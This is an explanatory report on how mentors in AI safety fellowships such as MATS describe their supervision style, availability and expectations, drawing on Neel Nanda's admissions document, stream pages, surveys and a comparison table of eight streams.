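# Mentor Expectations Documents in AI Safety Mentorship Programs

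## Why mentors and fellows are mismatched

An expectations document states how a mentor supervises and what they expect of the people they supervise. In AI safety, mentors usually publish one around the time a program takes applications, so that newcomers can decide whom to apply to. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reprints a short example from a team of mentors at New York University. The team told applicants to expect a one-hour weekly meeting for each project, occasional individual meetings, detailed comments on drafts, and replies to messages usually within 48 hours. Participants could pick a project and mentor at the start, or propose their own project if it suited the mentors' interests.

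A mismatch is a pairing in which the supervision a fellow wants or needs differs from what the mentor gives. Two fellows in the same program, with the same stipend and office, can get quite different supervision, and neither can easily tell beforehand which kind they will get. Mentors therefore have a reason to write down how they supervise.

### How the programs pair people

Many of these documents come from MATS, a full-time research fellowship that has paired newcomers to AI safety with established researchers since late 2021. The name originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and older texts call the fellows "scholars". Each mentor or group of mentors runs a stream with its own research agenda and fellows. The next cohort is scheduled for January 19 to April 10, 2027, mainly in Berkeley and London. Fellows get a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and a compute budget.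 After the twelve weeks, they can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of applicants get one.

MATS has grown quickly. In the summer of 2023 it had 60 fellows and 15 mentors. By the summer of 2025 it had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, according to its own figures. For the summer of 2026, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's data, reports about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers.

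Every fellow also has a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps with planning, obstacles and accountability. The role grew out of a trial in autumn 2023 with Ethan Perez, a mentor and Anthropic researcher. A staff member met each of Perez's fellows weekly to ask about progress, obstacles and any feedback for Perez, then sent him a report of their answers. Perez said these reports gave him almost all of the value of his own individual check-ins.

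MATS (2025) told applicants to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, with more frequent contact over Slack. Some mentors set their own figure. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, offers each pair of fellows an hour and a half a week in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*. SPAR, a part-time program in which mentors lead small teams through three-month projects, asks its mentors for a weekly team meeting, an individual meeting with each mentee every week or two, regular contact on a messaging platform, and a system for tracking tasks. SPAR mentors typically spend between 2 and 10 hours a week on a project. They commit to a level of involvement when they propose the project, and SPAR advises them not to take on more mentees than that level allows.

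Minimums like these specify how much contact a mentor and fellow should have, but not how they should use the time. One mentor may spend an hour on a bug in the code, and another on whether the project is worth doing.

In its 2025 call, MATS told applicants that mentors "vary considerably" in how much they influence the choice of project, whether they focus on low-level details or strategy, how far they stress outputs over process, and how available they are for meetings. MATS (2026) described the variation as intentional and listed how directive a mentor is among the differences. It also suggested that people reconsider applying if they mainly want a structured curriculum or "tightly scoped tasks with well-defined answers". This is useful advice about the program, but applicants still have to find out which streams leave fellows alone.

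### What differs from mentor to mentor

*Picking Mentors For Research Programmes* (Raymond Douglas, 2023) gives a fuller list of the differences. Douglas drew on his time as a fellow in the summer 2023 cohort and posted the list that November on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use. It is one participant's view, and he marks some of it as rough impression. His premise is that nobody gets everything in one mentor, so applicants always have to trade some qualities for others and should know which ones matter to them.

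Douglas starts with the role mentors want fellows to fill. Some mentors want engineers who will implement experiments. Some want something like research assistants, who help develop the mentor's agenda, and others want near-independent researchers who will find their own line of work in the mentor's area. Douglas saw mismatches in both directions. Some fellows wavered at the start because they were waiting for direction from mentors who wanted them to find their own, which not all of the mentors had made clear. Other fellows more or less received a finished project when they would have liked more say.

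His rough impression was that junior mentors tended to want collaborators, while senior mentors with developed agendas wanted either people to run experiments or people who needed no direction. If that holds, a wrong guess does the most harm with senior mentors, because their expectations are at opposite extremes. Rocket and colleagues surveyed the following cohort and found that the middle ground was more common. Mentors most often "shaped" their fellows' research, while some assigned topics or offered a list to choose from.

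In the same survey, a fellow with two mentors reported a mismatch of the kind Douglas describes, writing that their "styles and expectations didn't quite match up". One mentor wanted only to code, not discuss the larger picture, which the fellow did not realise soon enough. The other left the direction so open that the fellow felt mostly alone. Every mentor in that cohort, like the New York University team, had written a "personal fit statement" for applicants, so this pairing had one too, but it did not prevent the trouble. One anonymous comment can't show whether the statement was vague or wrong, or whether the fellow had not taken it in.

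Next on Douglas's list is availability, which covers scheduled meetings, whether the mentor will read and comment on drafts, and how quickly and thoroughly they answer messages. Some mentors came into the office regularly, while others who lived in the Bay Area almost never did. Fellows in the winter 2023-24 cohort reported that their mentors spent a median of 2 hours a week communicating with them and a mean of 3 hours, which implies that some fellows got much more time than the typical one. One fellow thought their mentor was "probably not involved enough" and knew the project only at a high level. The same fellow described the mentor as encouraging and the arrangement as great for intellectual freedom, and another fellow might have been delighted with it.

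In Douglas's experience, having a remote mentor makes all of this harder. His own team's mentor was on another continent. He doubts that the team was in the bottom quarter for mentor time, but every conversation was slightly harder, open-ended discussion was difficult, and a mentor who never visits the office can't see that someone is stuck. He wishes the team had realised sooner that they could treat their mentor more as a collaborator and less as a boss to send reports to. On-site researchers make up for some of this. In the winter survey, one fellow with a remote mentor had a single meeting of 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end, mostly spent on giving updates, while another said that talking problems through with the mentor "in the room (virtually)" had been hugely valuable.

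Several of Douglas's other dimensions concern temperament. Some mentors praise often and others rarely, and some fellows find it disheartening to go without praise. Some mentors volunteer exactly what they think a fellow is doing wrong, while others wait to be asked. Douglas doubts that any mentor would refuse to give an opinion when asked, but a fellow needs to know whether a mentor who says nothing has no concerns or just hasn't been asked.

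Standards also vary between streams. In some, fellows stayed late into the evening more often, or the mentor more strongly expected the work to lead to a publication. The official workload is a poor guide to actual hours. The 2025 call said it was generally 40 hours a week, but *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, by a fellow in the January to March 2026 cohort, estimates that most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays, sometimes 14, plus some hours at the weekend, though this is one person's guess about other people's hours. Fellows don't necessarily object to long hours. Of the 56 who answered a question about work-life balance after the winter 2023-24 program, 44 found it appropriate, 8 said they had worked too much and 4 too little.

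Douglas also lists a mentor's expertise, management experience, connections and weirdness, which some fellows enjoy and others can't stand. His last point, which he calls slightly awkward, is that Berkeley has a social scene around this research, with wild parties, romances and old grievances. Some mentors belong to it, and some are better than others at keeping professional boundaries. Mentors probably wouldn't rate themselves on this in public.

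### Why people find out late

Mentors do most of the screening. Rocket and colleagues describe MATS's approach as mentor-centric, meaning that the program chooses mentors first and then selects fellows to the mentors' specifications. In winter 2023-24, MATS admitted 15% of 429 applicants to the main research phase, and individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Mentors set demanding questions and tasks, and some applicants also took a coding test.

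According to *MATS fellow selection*, applicants' submissions explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, depending on the cohort. Coding test scores predicted who got in but had essentially no relation to those ratings. Poor fit may account for some of the unexplained variation, as may luck, the choice of project and noise in the ratings.

Applicants have much less to go on. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, one applicant describes carefully reading each mentor's past papers, then learning in some interviews that the mentor's current interests were unrelated to them. Applicants also can't learn much from papers about how a mentor supervises. Douglas points out that programs select mentors far more for their research than for their mentoring. Rocket and colleagues list six considerations for choosing mentors, one of which combines mentoring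 experience with research experience. MATS can be selective, since for winter 2024-25 it heard from 87 prospective mentors who together wanted 223 fellows, when it expected to accept 80.

Once the program starts, admitting to a problem can feel risky to fellows, because their mentor's endorsement counts towards the extension and may matter to outside funders. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge this as part of their case for research managers. One mentor told them that the manager's weekly meetings brought up small problems and dissatisfactions that the mentor would otherwise have caught much later or not at all. Another switched from group meetings to individual ones after receiving fellows' feedback through the research manager. In *What I Like About MATS and Research Management*, a staff member mentions helping people make the most of a 30-minute slot with their mentor. Research managers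 help fix problems after mentors and fellows are paired, whereas an expectations document has to help before then.

### How fellows rate their mentors

Mismatch does not seem to be the usual experience. Fellows in MATS's winter 2023-24 cohort rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, about the same as the summer before, and 38% called it the most valuable part of the program. In 2024, MATS also surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 people responded, a little under half of those eligible. Among them, 72% rated mentorship as the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their fellow participants.

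These numbers are old, and the program has since grown and changed. The newest figure is an average of 9.4 out of 10, which MATS reported in January 2026 for its latest program, but it rates "the experience" and so can't be compared directly with the 8.1 for mentorship. A closer comparison is the 9.2 that the winter 2023-24 fellows gave when asked how likely they were to recommend MATS.

These averages don't measure mismatches, since a fellow can admire a mentor and still have wanted something else from them. According to the alumni survey, some mentors were less valuable, generally because they had very limited time for their fellows or less experience of mentoring. A candid document could warn applicants about either problem, though it wouldn't give the mentor more time.

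### What mentors said in reply

Douglas advised finding out about a mentor by asking people who had worked with them. He guessed that most would answer a short message with specific questions. Failing that, he suggested using second-hand impressions, which are noisy, and the mentor's public writing. He did not suggest asking the mentor, and two mentors raised this in the comments.

One was new to MATS and almost certainly Erik Jenner, whom Rocket and colleagues list among that winter's new mentors. Jenner thought that mentors could say a lot of useful things about themselves, though on the more subjective points he would put more weight on what previous mentees say. He then described what working with him would be like. He was among the most junior mentors in the program, with about four years of experience in machine learning research and a little over two in AI safety. He had co-mentored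 two larger projects as part of internships at CHAI, an AI safety center at the University of California, Berkeley, and had supervised about five people on smaller projects or informally. He granted that inexperience had disadvantages, but said it might also make for a more collaborative atmosphere, and he had time for things that busier mentors skip, such as reviewing code.

Jenner wanted people who would either collaborate on existing projects or start new ones close to his own interests, probably based on a mixture of his ideas and theirs. He had plenty of engineering work but offered it only to people who explicitly wanted it, because by default he aimed to help people work towards developing their own ideas. He was probably a poor fit for anyone planning to work very independently from scratch. He lived in Berkeley, expected to be in the MATS office regularly, and invited questions from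 anyone whose decision to apply might depend on the answer.

This is effectively a short expectations document. It covers Douglas's dimensions of role, availability and experience, but not how often Jenner praises people, how blunt he is or what hours he expects. Those are largely the subjective points on which he had just recommended asking former mentees, and a mentor as new as Jenner has few former mentees to ask.

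Another commenter thought that students overvalue hard, ambitious projects, and that it is a good sign when a mentor proposes an easy one that teaches useful skills. Another person replied that new graduate students at top computer science programs, if anything, lean too far towards straightforward projects, but agreed that many early MATS fellows had overvalued ambitious ones. A fellow who makes this mistake may turn down a suitable mentor because the project sounds dull.

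Nanda was almost certainly the other mentor who endorsed asking directly. He guessed that many mentors don't go out of their way to share this kind of information but would answer applicants who asked, especially those they already wanted to take on. In the summer 2026 round, however, applicants still had to choose specific streams before any stream ranked them or made an offer, so they had to choose before the point when Nanda expects mentors to be most forthcoming. Nanda himself referred readers to his MATS admissions document and offered more detail to anyone who emailed him specific questions.

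## Neel Nanda's admissions document

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internals of AI models to understand how they work. He has worked with about 60 fellows, according to his MATS stream page, *Neel Nanda*.

Nanda published his admissions document in August 2025, with a call for people to join him in January 2026. It is far longer than the New York University team's statement. Much of it covers the application, including examples of past successful applications and a long list of problems he would like people to work on. A question-and-answer section then describes what he does as a supervisor and who might not want to apply.

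Nanda also tells applicants not to rely on his older papers. He is now fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering models, and prefers to study their high-level properties or use interpretability for something practical. His applicants can therefore learn about this change before they start, whereas *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes finding out about such changes in interviews.

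### From application to research phase

Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They send Nanda a write-up and an executive summary, for which they can take up to two extra hours. General learning beforehand doesn't count towards the limit. He strongly recommends using language models, because he wants to see how people perform with the tools they would really use, but he rejects write-ups that read like "LLM slop". People can also submit research they have already done, which he holds to a higher standard.

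Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. In an older version of his text, in MATS's *AI Interpretability*, he wrote that he much preferred a small, rigorous claim to a fascinating but overconfident one, and that he gave little weight to enthusiasm because it is easy to fake. He also wanted fellows who were excited about the same research questions as he was, but he advised applicants not to optimise for this and said he mentioned it only to be transparent. Applicants can't do much with this information, but those he rejects can learn from it that the reason may not have been their ability.

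About 32 applicants enter a paid, five-week exploration phase online. For the first three weeks they work part time, reading, going to talks and doing short projects with each other, and they decide how to divide the time. In the last two weeks they work full time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda then picks about 8 people for the research phase, based largely on how the sprint went.

Those 8 spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, working in pairs to write a paper. Nanda spends an hour and a half a week with each of the four pairs, about six hours in total, and also gives some support over Slack. Giving all 32 exploration participants the same attention would take 24 hours a week on top of running a team at DeepMind, which is presumably why they don't get it.

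Two fellows working a nominal 40 hours a week each put in 80 hours for every hour and a half with Nanda. He is therefore a hands-off mentor and leaves most decisions between meetings to the fellows. He exceeds the MATS minimum of an hour a week with each fellow only if a shared meeting counts in full for both.

Nanda was already selecting this way in winter 2023-24, when, according to MATS, his fellows did a month-long remote curriculum that ended in a sprint. Applicants did not always understand the odds. At one time MATS told them that people in what was then called the training phase would move on to the research phase "by default". One reader, who had heard of people learning only near the end that they would not continue, asked what that meant. The reply was that only two mentors, Nanda and one other, were actively planning to cut numbers.

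In the older version of his document, Nanda warned that fewer than half would get through. In August 2025 he specified that 8 of 32 would, and promised decisions on November 6 for a January 5 start, which leaves people two months to make other plans. This improvement took little effort and directly addresses the complaint.

The summer 2026 round kept the same numbers. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gave a deadline of December 23, an exploration phase from February 2 to March 6 and a research phase from June 1 to August 21. Nanda's applications opened before those of the other streams to make room for the extra exploration phase. The year before, his applications had already closed when MATS (2025) opened the general round on March 19, so anyone who waited for the main announcement was too late to apply to him.

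MATS announced a general deadline of September 6, 2026 for its winter 2027 cohort, without mentioning a separate one for Nanda. Nanda's sprint seems to still be running, though, because Arthur Conmy, another mentor for that cohort, plans to interview people from it whom Nanda doesn't get to work with, according to his MATS page, *Arthur Conmy*.

### What Nanda thinks a supervisor adds

Nanda argues that six hours a week, though not much for eight people, can be enough. The fellows do the day-to-day coding and execution, but research also needs research taste, which is judgment about which problems and experiments are worth doing. People acquire taste slowly because the feedback is poor. It can take months to find out that a project was a bad choice, compared with minutes for a faulty script, so people get few chances to learn from their choices.

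Using taste, however, takes little time. An experienced researcher can listen to a week's results and point out within minutes that the experiment doesn't rule out a more mundane explanation. Nanda therefore describes his main role as lending fellows his taste while they develop their own.

Nanda helps with strategy, such as choosing a problem, deciding which direction to try first and recognising a dead end. He helps fellows design experiments that would settle a question and judge when the evidence is strong enough. He also knows the field, so he can point to a relevant paper or technique before a fellow reinvents it. Some people also find it useful to have a light-touch manager who gives them validation, accountability and clarity. Elsewhere he has said that pushing fellows to abandon a failing direction is one of the most valuable things he does for them.

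A fellow could follow good advice for 12 weeks and leave with a good paper but no better judgment. Nanda's remedy, from his general advice to newcomers, is to predict the mentor's answers before each meeting and ask about any surprises. He also suggests privately scoring research ideas out of ten, then comparing scores with the mentor. This gives the fellow several corrections a week instead of one verdict at the end of the project.

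The argument from taste explains fairly convincingly why a busy senior researcher is worth having as a mentor, but it assumes a lot about the fellow. The fellow must be able to turn a few minutes of advice into a week of work and, by the next meeting, notice and describe what has gone wrong. A mentor's taste is little help to someone who loses four days to a broken software library, although a partner may help. The mentor also needs good taste, and Nanda himself warns newcomers that many mentors lack it. He advises them not to chase the most famous supervisors, who often have the least time.

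Nanda also passes on feedback from past fellows. They said he was good at finding flaws in their work and generating ideas, and that he was motivating and invested in their projects. They also said he expects people to be able to work independently and can be fairly blunt.

The published feedback is a partial substitute for asking former fellows directly, which Douglas advised. Fellows who may need a reference from Nanda chose what to tell him, and he chose what to publish. The criticisms are easier to believe than the praise because he had little reason to invent them, but admitting to being blunt carries little risk in a field that values candour.

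### Who should not apply

Nanda answers the question "Why shouldn't I apply?" He starts with the time the application takes, and suggests that people who don't think it sounds fun probably shouldn't do it. People with full-time jobs may struggle to make time for the exploration phase. Most of its events run from 5pm to 8pm UK time, which for most of October 2025 meant 9:30pm to 12:30am in India and 1am to 4am in Japan. He adds that people can get value from the phase without attending the events.

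The exploration phase is also fairly competitive, which some people find very stressful. Nanda says participants are generally nice and cooperative, especially as they want to form teams, but some find it hard to stop thinking about their chances. The phase is also unstructured, which he says works great for some people and poorly for others. He provides opportunities, resources and advice, but he is one person supporting more than 30 participants.

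Applicants know things about themselves that Nanda can't see in a write-up, such as whether they sleep badly when competing with friends or drift without deadlines. Few would volunteer this to someone deciding whether to admit them. When Nanda describes the program's conditions, applicants can judge privately whether they would suit them. Those who withdraw save at least 12 hours of work and possibly avoid five bad weeks.

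This works only if the warning is specific enough for readers to tell whether it applies to them. The event times are easily specific enough. "Fairly competitive" is vague on its own, but much less so once the reader knows that 32 people are competing for 8 places.

The warning about structure is harder to use because people who have never done unstructured research don't know whether they would be good at it. Nanda welcomes such people; 5 of his 8 fellows in summer 2025 had minimal experience in the field. He also advertises conference papers and jobs at leading AI companies, which gives ambitious readers a reason to decide that the warnings don't apply to them.

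Warnings can also put off people who would have done well. Nanda tries to keep applicants from ruling themselves out over credentials. He lists the backgrounds of 33 fellows from his four most recent cohorts, including 9 current or recent machine learning PhD students, 7 undergraduates, 5 former software engineers and 2 quantitative traders. In the older version, he told applicants they didn't need to be strong mathematicians. It seems right to reassure applicants about credentials rather than temperament, since he can judge their skill from the task but has to rely largely on them to judge their own temperament.

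All of these warnings concern the application and the exploration phase, not the 12 weeks of supervision. Nanda mentions his bluntness and the independence he expects under a separate question about how a supervisor adds value, at the end of a sentence that begins with praise. Those facts matter most for judging whether an applicant would be a poor match for Nanda himself, and a reader who looks only at the reasons not to apply will miss them.

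### Trying the work first

People learn things about themselves from doing the application task that they couldn't learn from a description. They have to choose a problem, get unstuck without help and decide what their results mean. Nanda considers this a fairly realistic simulation of research and encourages people who are unsure about the field to try it. Some unsuccessful applicants have told him that they enjoyed it enough to pursue a research career. Others presumably learn that they don't want one, which is also useful to know before moving to Berkeley.

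Other streams have selected people quite differently. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes a process that took the applicant 31 hours, including written answers for 13 mentors and interviews that usually lasted 15 to 30 minutes. In a comment quoted there, Nanda said that his stream relied heavily on a work task and had no interviews. Some of the other mentors used the interview to answer the applicant's questions, which gave the applicant an impression of the mentor as well as the project. Without interviews, Nanda's applicants learn less about him, though they learn more about the work.

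The coding test was nearly useless for predicting performance in MATS's own data. A research task ought to do better because it is much closer to the job, but Nanda gives no figures on this and calls his assessments "super noisy".

In the exploration phase, participants also have collaborators, face competition and decide for several weeks how to spend their time. Collaborators matter because fellows in the research phase share their meetings and paper with a partner, and a bad partner could do as much harm as an unsuitable mentor. The short projects let participants find out whom they work well with before the sprint. But Nanda doesn't promise them regular meetings about their own projects, so some fellows may not properly experience his supervision until the research phase.

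### The results Nanda reports

Nanda reports that the median participant rates the exploration phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. In summer 2025, five participants who did not continue with him after this phase found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part. He also helped 8 to 10 such participants write papers based on their sprints. Unsuccessful candidates can try again in the next cohort.

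Across the stream, Nanda says he has mentored 50 junior researchers in three years, and he counts more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences. Seven former fellows do interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two lead teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. One of those two is presumably Joseph Bloom. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Nanda mentored Bloom in winter 2023-24, and Bloom heads the institute's work on model transparency.

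Nanda is slightly inconsistent about publications. He writes in one place that all recent fellows have published their paper at a top venue, but in a footnote he writes that almost all have, and that many papers are too recent to have finished peer review. The footnote is safer to rely on. The career details also go out of date quickly. For example, he describes Conmy, a former fellow, as leading a team at DeepMind, but Conmy now works at Anthropic.

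These are impressive results, but Nanda is very selective. Everyone in the research phase has impressed him with about 12 hours of research and then outperformed most of a strong group in a two-week version of the same job. Many of them might have published with another supervisor. Conmy and Josh Engels, another fellow, had several great interpretability papers before they started, and Nanda reports only that they say he still added "a fair amount of value". He has attributed a good part of his fellows' recent improvement to better language models.

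Comparing the people who just made the cut after the sprint with those who just missed it would give a better idea of what the research phase adds. It would not show the document's effect, because both groups had access to the same document.

The exploration ratings are also weak because participants have to guess how they would otherwise have spent five weeks. Nanda doesn't say how many answered, and some may have given higher ratings because they hoped for his help with a paper. The ratings also leave out everyone he rejected after the first task. None of his figures include people who decided not to apply after reading his warnings, though the document may have helped them most.

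## How MATS stream pages describe supervision

Other MATS mentors describe their supervision much more briefly than Nanda, on stream pages that the program publishes in a common format. Under "Mentorship style", mentors describe their meetings and how fellows can reach them between meetings. "Fellows we are looking for" covers skills and experience, and often how independently fellows should be able to work. "Project selection" covers who proposes the projects and when fellows have to choose one. Some mentors also list who would not be a good fit.

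MATS's *LawZero* is among the most detailed of these pages. LawZero, a research organisation co-led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives each fellow a primary and a secondary mentor, who together cover research and engineering. Fellows meet both for at least an hour a week and can typically reach them by email or Slack on any workday. In the first week, the mentors present possible projects. Fellows then explore them by reading the literature, replicating a paper or building a demo, and everyone agrees on a project by the end of the second week. After that, the mentors may reassign a project only in exceptional circumstances, such as a discovery that changes the direction of the research.

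A page like this answers most of Douglas's questions about a mentor's role and availability. But the form has no heading for temperament or working hours, so applicants may have to find out some other way whether a mentor is blunt or expects weekend work.

Some pages also label the amount of contact with the mentor, which makes streams easy to compare. MATS's *TAIGR* describes the technical AI governance research stream of Stephen Casper, an assistant professor at Harvard, and labels him "High-touch (+2 hours of weekly 1:1s)". MATS's *Victoria Krakovna* labels Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, "Standard (1-2 hours of weekly 1:1s)".

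Other wording looks standard too. The sentence "Mentor(s) will talk through project ideas with scholar" appears on Arthur Conmy's page and several others, including MATS's *Stephen Casper (Cas)* for summer 2026. It would be true of almost any mentor, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. *TAIGR* is more informative. There, Casper offers to refine ideas with fellows wherever their interests and skills overlap, and most wants a clear account of how the project would make a difference.

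### Eight streams compared

The table compares Casper and LawZero with six other streams from 2026 and winter 2027. Google DeepMind researchers lead two of them. MATS's *David Lindner* describes one, and MATS's list of empirical streams includes the other, whose mentor is "generally quite hands-off". MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* covers a small Berkeley non-profit that does mostly theoretical work, and MATS's *Abram Demski* also covers a theorist. MATS's *Anthropic* describes a stream that eleven mentors share. The last row covers a biosecurity mentor from MATS's autumn 2026 program. A dash doesn't mean that a mentor never gave a reply time.

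| Stream | Meeting time | Reply time | Who picks the project | Independence expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Casper | Over 2 hours of individual meetings a week | – | Casper and the fellow refine ideas together | High; fellows should already have taken projects from idea to publication, mostly independently |
| Hands-off Google DeepMind mentor | 30 to 60 minutes a week, plus an optional 30 minutes a month on careers and skills | Slack and ad hoc meetings | Fellow chooses from about 5 proposals or makes a good case for another | Fellow fully owns the project |
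| David Lindner | One meeting a week for each project | Slack for quick feedback | Fellows choose from Lindner's list | Fellows run experiments and decide low-level details |
| ARC | At least 1 hour a week; 2 to 3 hours is "not uncommon" | – | Mentor and fellow decide together, within ARC's goals | Preferably able to work without a formal problem statement |
| Abram Demski | 1 hour individually and 2 hours in a group each week, open to change | – | Demski and the fellow discuss topics and aim to settle by week 2 | Fellows work mainly with Demski |
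| LawZero | At least 1 hour a week with both mentors | Typically available every workday | Mentors propose; both sides agree by the end of week 2 | In implementation, but not in research |
| Anthropic | Weekly, with mentors and collaborators | – | Fellows hear pitches and state preferences; the stream assigns projects | Primary mentor makes the main decisions at key milestones |
| Biosecurity mentor | 30 minutes every Monday and Thursday | Typically within a day | Fellow, if the mentor agrees | Fellow does the technical work alone |

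### How much contact fellows get

Despite MATS's one-hour minimum, several mentors offer less by default. The hands-off DeepMind mentor and the mentors of two other biosecurity streams in MATS's autumn program may meet people for only half an hour. Halcyon, which backs new organisations in AI safety and biosecurity, schedules 45 minutes every other week, according to MATS, though fellows can message its partners at any time. The staff member who mentioned helping people with a 30-minute slot also called half an hour a week the default.

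MATS may be counting ad hoc calls towards the hour. Even so, the hour isn't a minimum for scheduled meetings, so the figure for the stream is a better guide for applicants.

The hours aren't directly comparable. Conmy's scheduled hour is a group meeting. Two or three fellows share Lindner's weekly meeting because he puts them in teams. Demski's default is three hours, but only one is individual, and outside collaborators may join the other two. Casper's label covers only individual meetings, so his fellows probably get more personal attention than Demski's despite the smaller number.

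Reply times matter most to fellows with few meetings. Someone who gets stuck the day after a weekly meeting could lose most of a week if the mentor doesn't answer messages. Asymmetric Security, a company that responds to cyberattacks, promises its fellows a reply within a day. A mentor in MATS's empirical track typically replies within two days and finds daily updates from fellows very useful. In MATS's list for founders, the SL5 Task Force, which is building a prototype secure data center, says it takes a few hours to give general feedback and one to three days to review code or other work in depth. Listing the two times separately is more helpful than giving a single figure because a mentor can answer a quick question between meetings but may need to set aside an afternoon to review code.

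All of these are mentors' own estimates. A fellow from the January to March 2026 cohort found that busy mentors were often unavailable by default but had patches of free time for Slack. The fellow advised answering a mentor's message immediately, because the mentor was probably free just then and midweek feedback was very valuable.

### What mentors mean by independence

LawZero distinguishes independence in research from independence in implementation. By default, it expects fellows to implement experiments about as independently as a computer science graduate student would, but it doesn't expect them to direct the research. It adjusts these expectations to the fellow's experience. This distinction makes many of the other pages easier to understand.

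The hands-off DeepMind mentor, for example, is fairly involved in choosing the project and proposes ones that seem important and tractable "to set scholars up for success". Fellows then run the project and consult the mentor as needed. The mentor gives feedback on direction and design, and occasionally suggests experiments, but wants fellows to treat this as advice rather than orders.

Lindner's fellows have less freedom. They work in teams on a project from his list and should not expect to pursue their own ideas. According to MATS, he divides the 12 weeks into fast-paced sprints with regular deadlines and milestones. Within those limits, fellows decide most of the details themselves. Both mentors want people who can run experiments without much help, but a fellow who works badly without deadlines would probably do better with Lindner.

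The biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude over the project and leaves the technical work to them. This mentor's strengths are strategy and policy, and the mentor writes, "I will not debug code." Conmy is much more involved and helps with obstacles outside meetings, but he too wants people who already execute quickly. In MATS's list of summer 2026 streams, he says he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute quickly from scratch. A beginner who needs help with basic engineering might be a poor match for either mentor.

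Casper's "High-touch" label could also mislead beginners into expecting plenty of help with the basics. He wants people who already have research taste and have finished projects mostly by themselves, and for summer 2026 he was looking for people who could "succeed even when not set up to succeed". He presumably wants to spend his two hours discussing research with someone who could manage without him. Applicants need to read both the number of hours offered and the level of independence expected, because one doesn't indicate the other.

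### Streams with many mentors

Applicants to the Anthropic stream can't tell from its page which mentor they will get, because Anthropic considers them for all of its mentors at once. The program begins with a session in which mentors pitch projects, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try projects before they submit preferences. The stream assigns projects from the second week, and the mentor who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor. Some projects also have co-mentors, who may be as involved as the primary mentor or may attend meetings only as needed.

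The stream was previously even broader. MATS described a "megastream" in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitched projects, though applicants could name mentors they were particularly interested in.

The pitches and the trial week let fellows see how mentors think and what the work is like, which they couldn't learn from a short description. Nanda's exploration phase does something similar, but it comes before he makes his final selection. Anthropic's fellows hear the pitches after joining the program, so someone who dislikes all the options can't easily switch to another stream.

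MATS's *Google DeepMind* also describes a joint stream. Its mentors promise a list of projects close to the start of the program, each with a primary mentor. Fellows can question the mentors and talk to each other before ranking projects, and can also name preferred teammates or mentors. The organisers try to satisfy as many of these preferences as possible. According to the page, the common approach is to give weekly guidance and let fellows make low-level decisions independently. That is accurate enough for both Lindner and the hands-off mentor, but it doesn't distinguish between them.

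Outside these joint streams, mentors vary in how far they let fellows shape the project. Asymmetric Security assigns the direction and leaves the tactics to the fellow. Jacob Merizian of the UK AI Security Institute, another "High-touch" mentor, is willing to suggest ideas or guide a project the fellow already has in mind. On his MATS page, *Jacob Merizian*, he says he would prefer the project to overlap with his own work because he can then give better advice. According to MATS, one theory mentor in London lets fellows try several problems but expects them to be working almost entirely on one by the third week.

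### Team Shard as description and advertisement

Alex Turner and Alex Cloud wrote the page for their stream, Team Shard, both to describe their supervision and to attract applicants. They told applicants for summer 2026 that, compared with other MATS streams, theirs had "some of the best team culture and the highest mentor investment". Each of them met every fellow for about 45 minutes a week, and the team had a weekly lunch in person. They contrasted this with a weekly half-hour call with a remote mentor. As an example of the culture, they said the team had lifted weights together twice a week in summer 2025.

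The claim about investment is fairly plausible, because an hour and a half of individual meetings is more than most streams in the table offer, though Casper promises more and ARC's fellows often get more. In a later version on Turner's website, updated after the early 2026 cohort finished, Turner and Cloud still promise the 45 minutes with Turner but only "sporadic meetings" with Cloud. This halves the regular individual time, although the sentence about mentor investment is the same.

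MATS's *Team Shard* labels the stream "High-touch", with over two hours of individual meetings a week, which is more than the total on either version of the mentors' own page. The label may include ad hoc meetings, or Turner may have more time now, since he was at Google DeepMind in early 2026 and MATS lists him as an independent researcher. Applicants who care about the difference can ask him. An older description on MATS's list says that fellows should "mostly figure things out on their own" outside meetings, though they are welcome to get in touch at any time.

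Turner and Cloud also publish testimonials from former fellows. One fellow praises Turner's calmness and the "stress-free environment" he creates, in which it feels easy to have lots of ideas and change direction. Another says they learned from the team how to make progress when everyone in the room is uncertain. In the longest testimonial, a fellow who worked closely with Cloud calls him "an amazing mentor" and doubts that people would grow as much elsewhere. However, according to the same page, fellows can now expect only occasional meetings with Cloud.

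The mentors chose these testimonials, and none mentions a fault like the bluntness Nanda reports in himself. They show what satisfied fellows liked, but not how many fellows were satisfied or what the others disliked. The page's list of former fellows who found good jobs has the same limitation.

The fellow who gave the advice about Slack was on Team Shard and wrote about it in a retrospective. This fellow also had a great time, and reported that the team spent about 5 of the 12 weeks exploring ideas and running small experiments before committing to a project. As far as the fellow could tell, most other teams spent two weeks at most. Applicants who want to develop their own ideas might love this, but it might alarm those who need a finished paper by the end of the program. The standard sentence about talking through project ideas also appears on Team Shard's MATS page, but it doesn't indicate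 how long the team might spend exploring.

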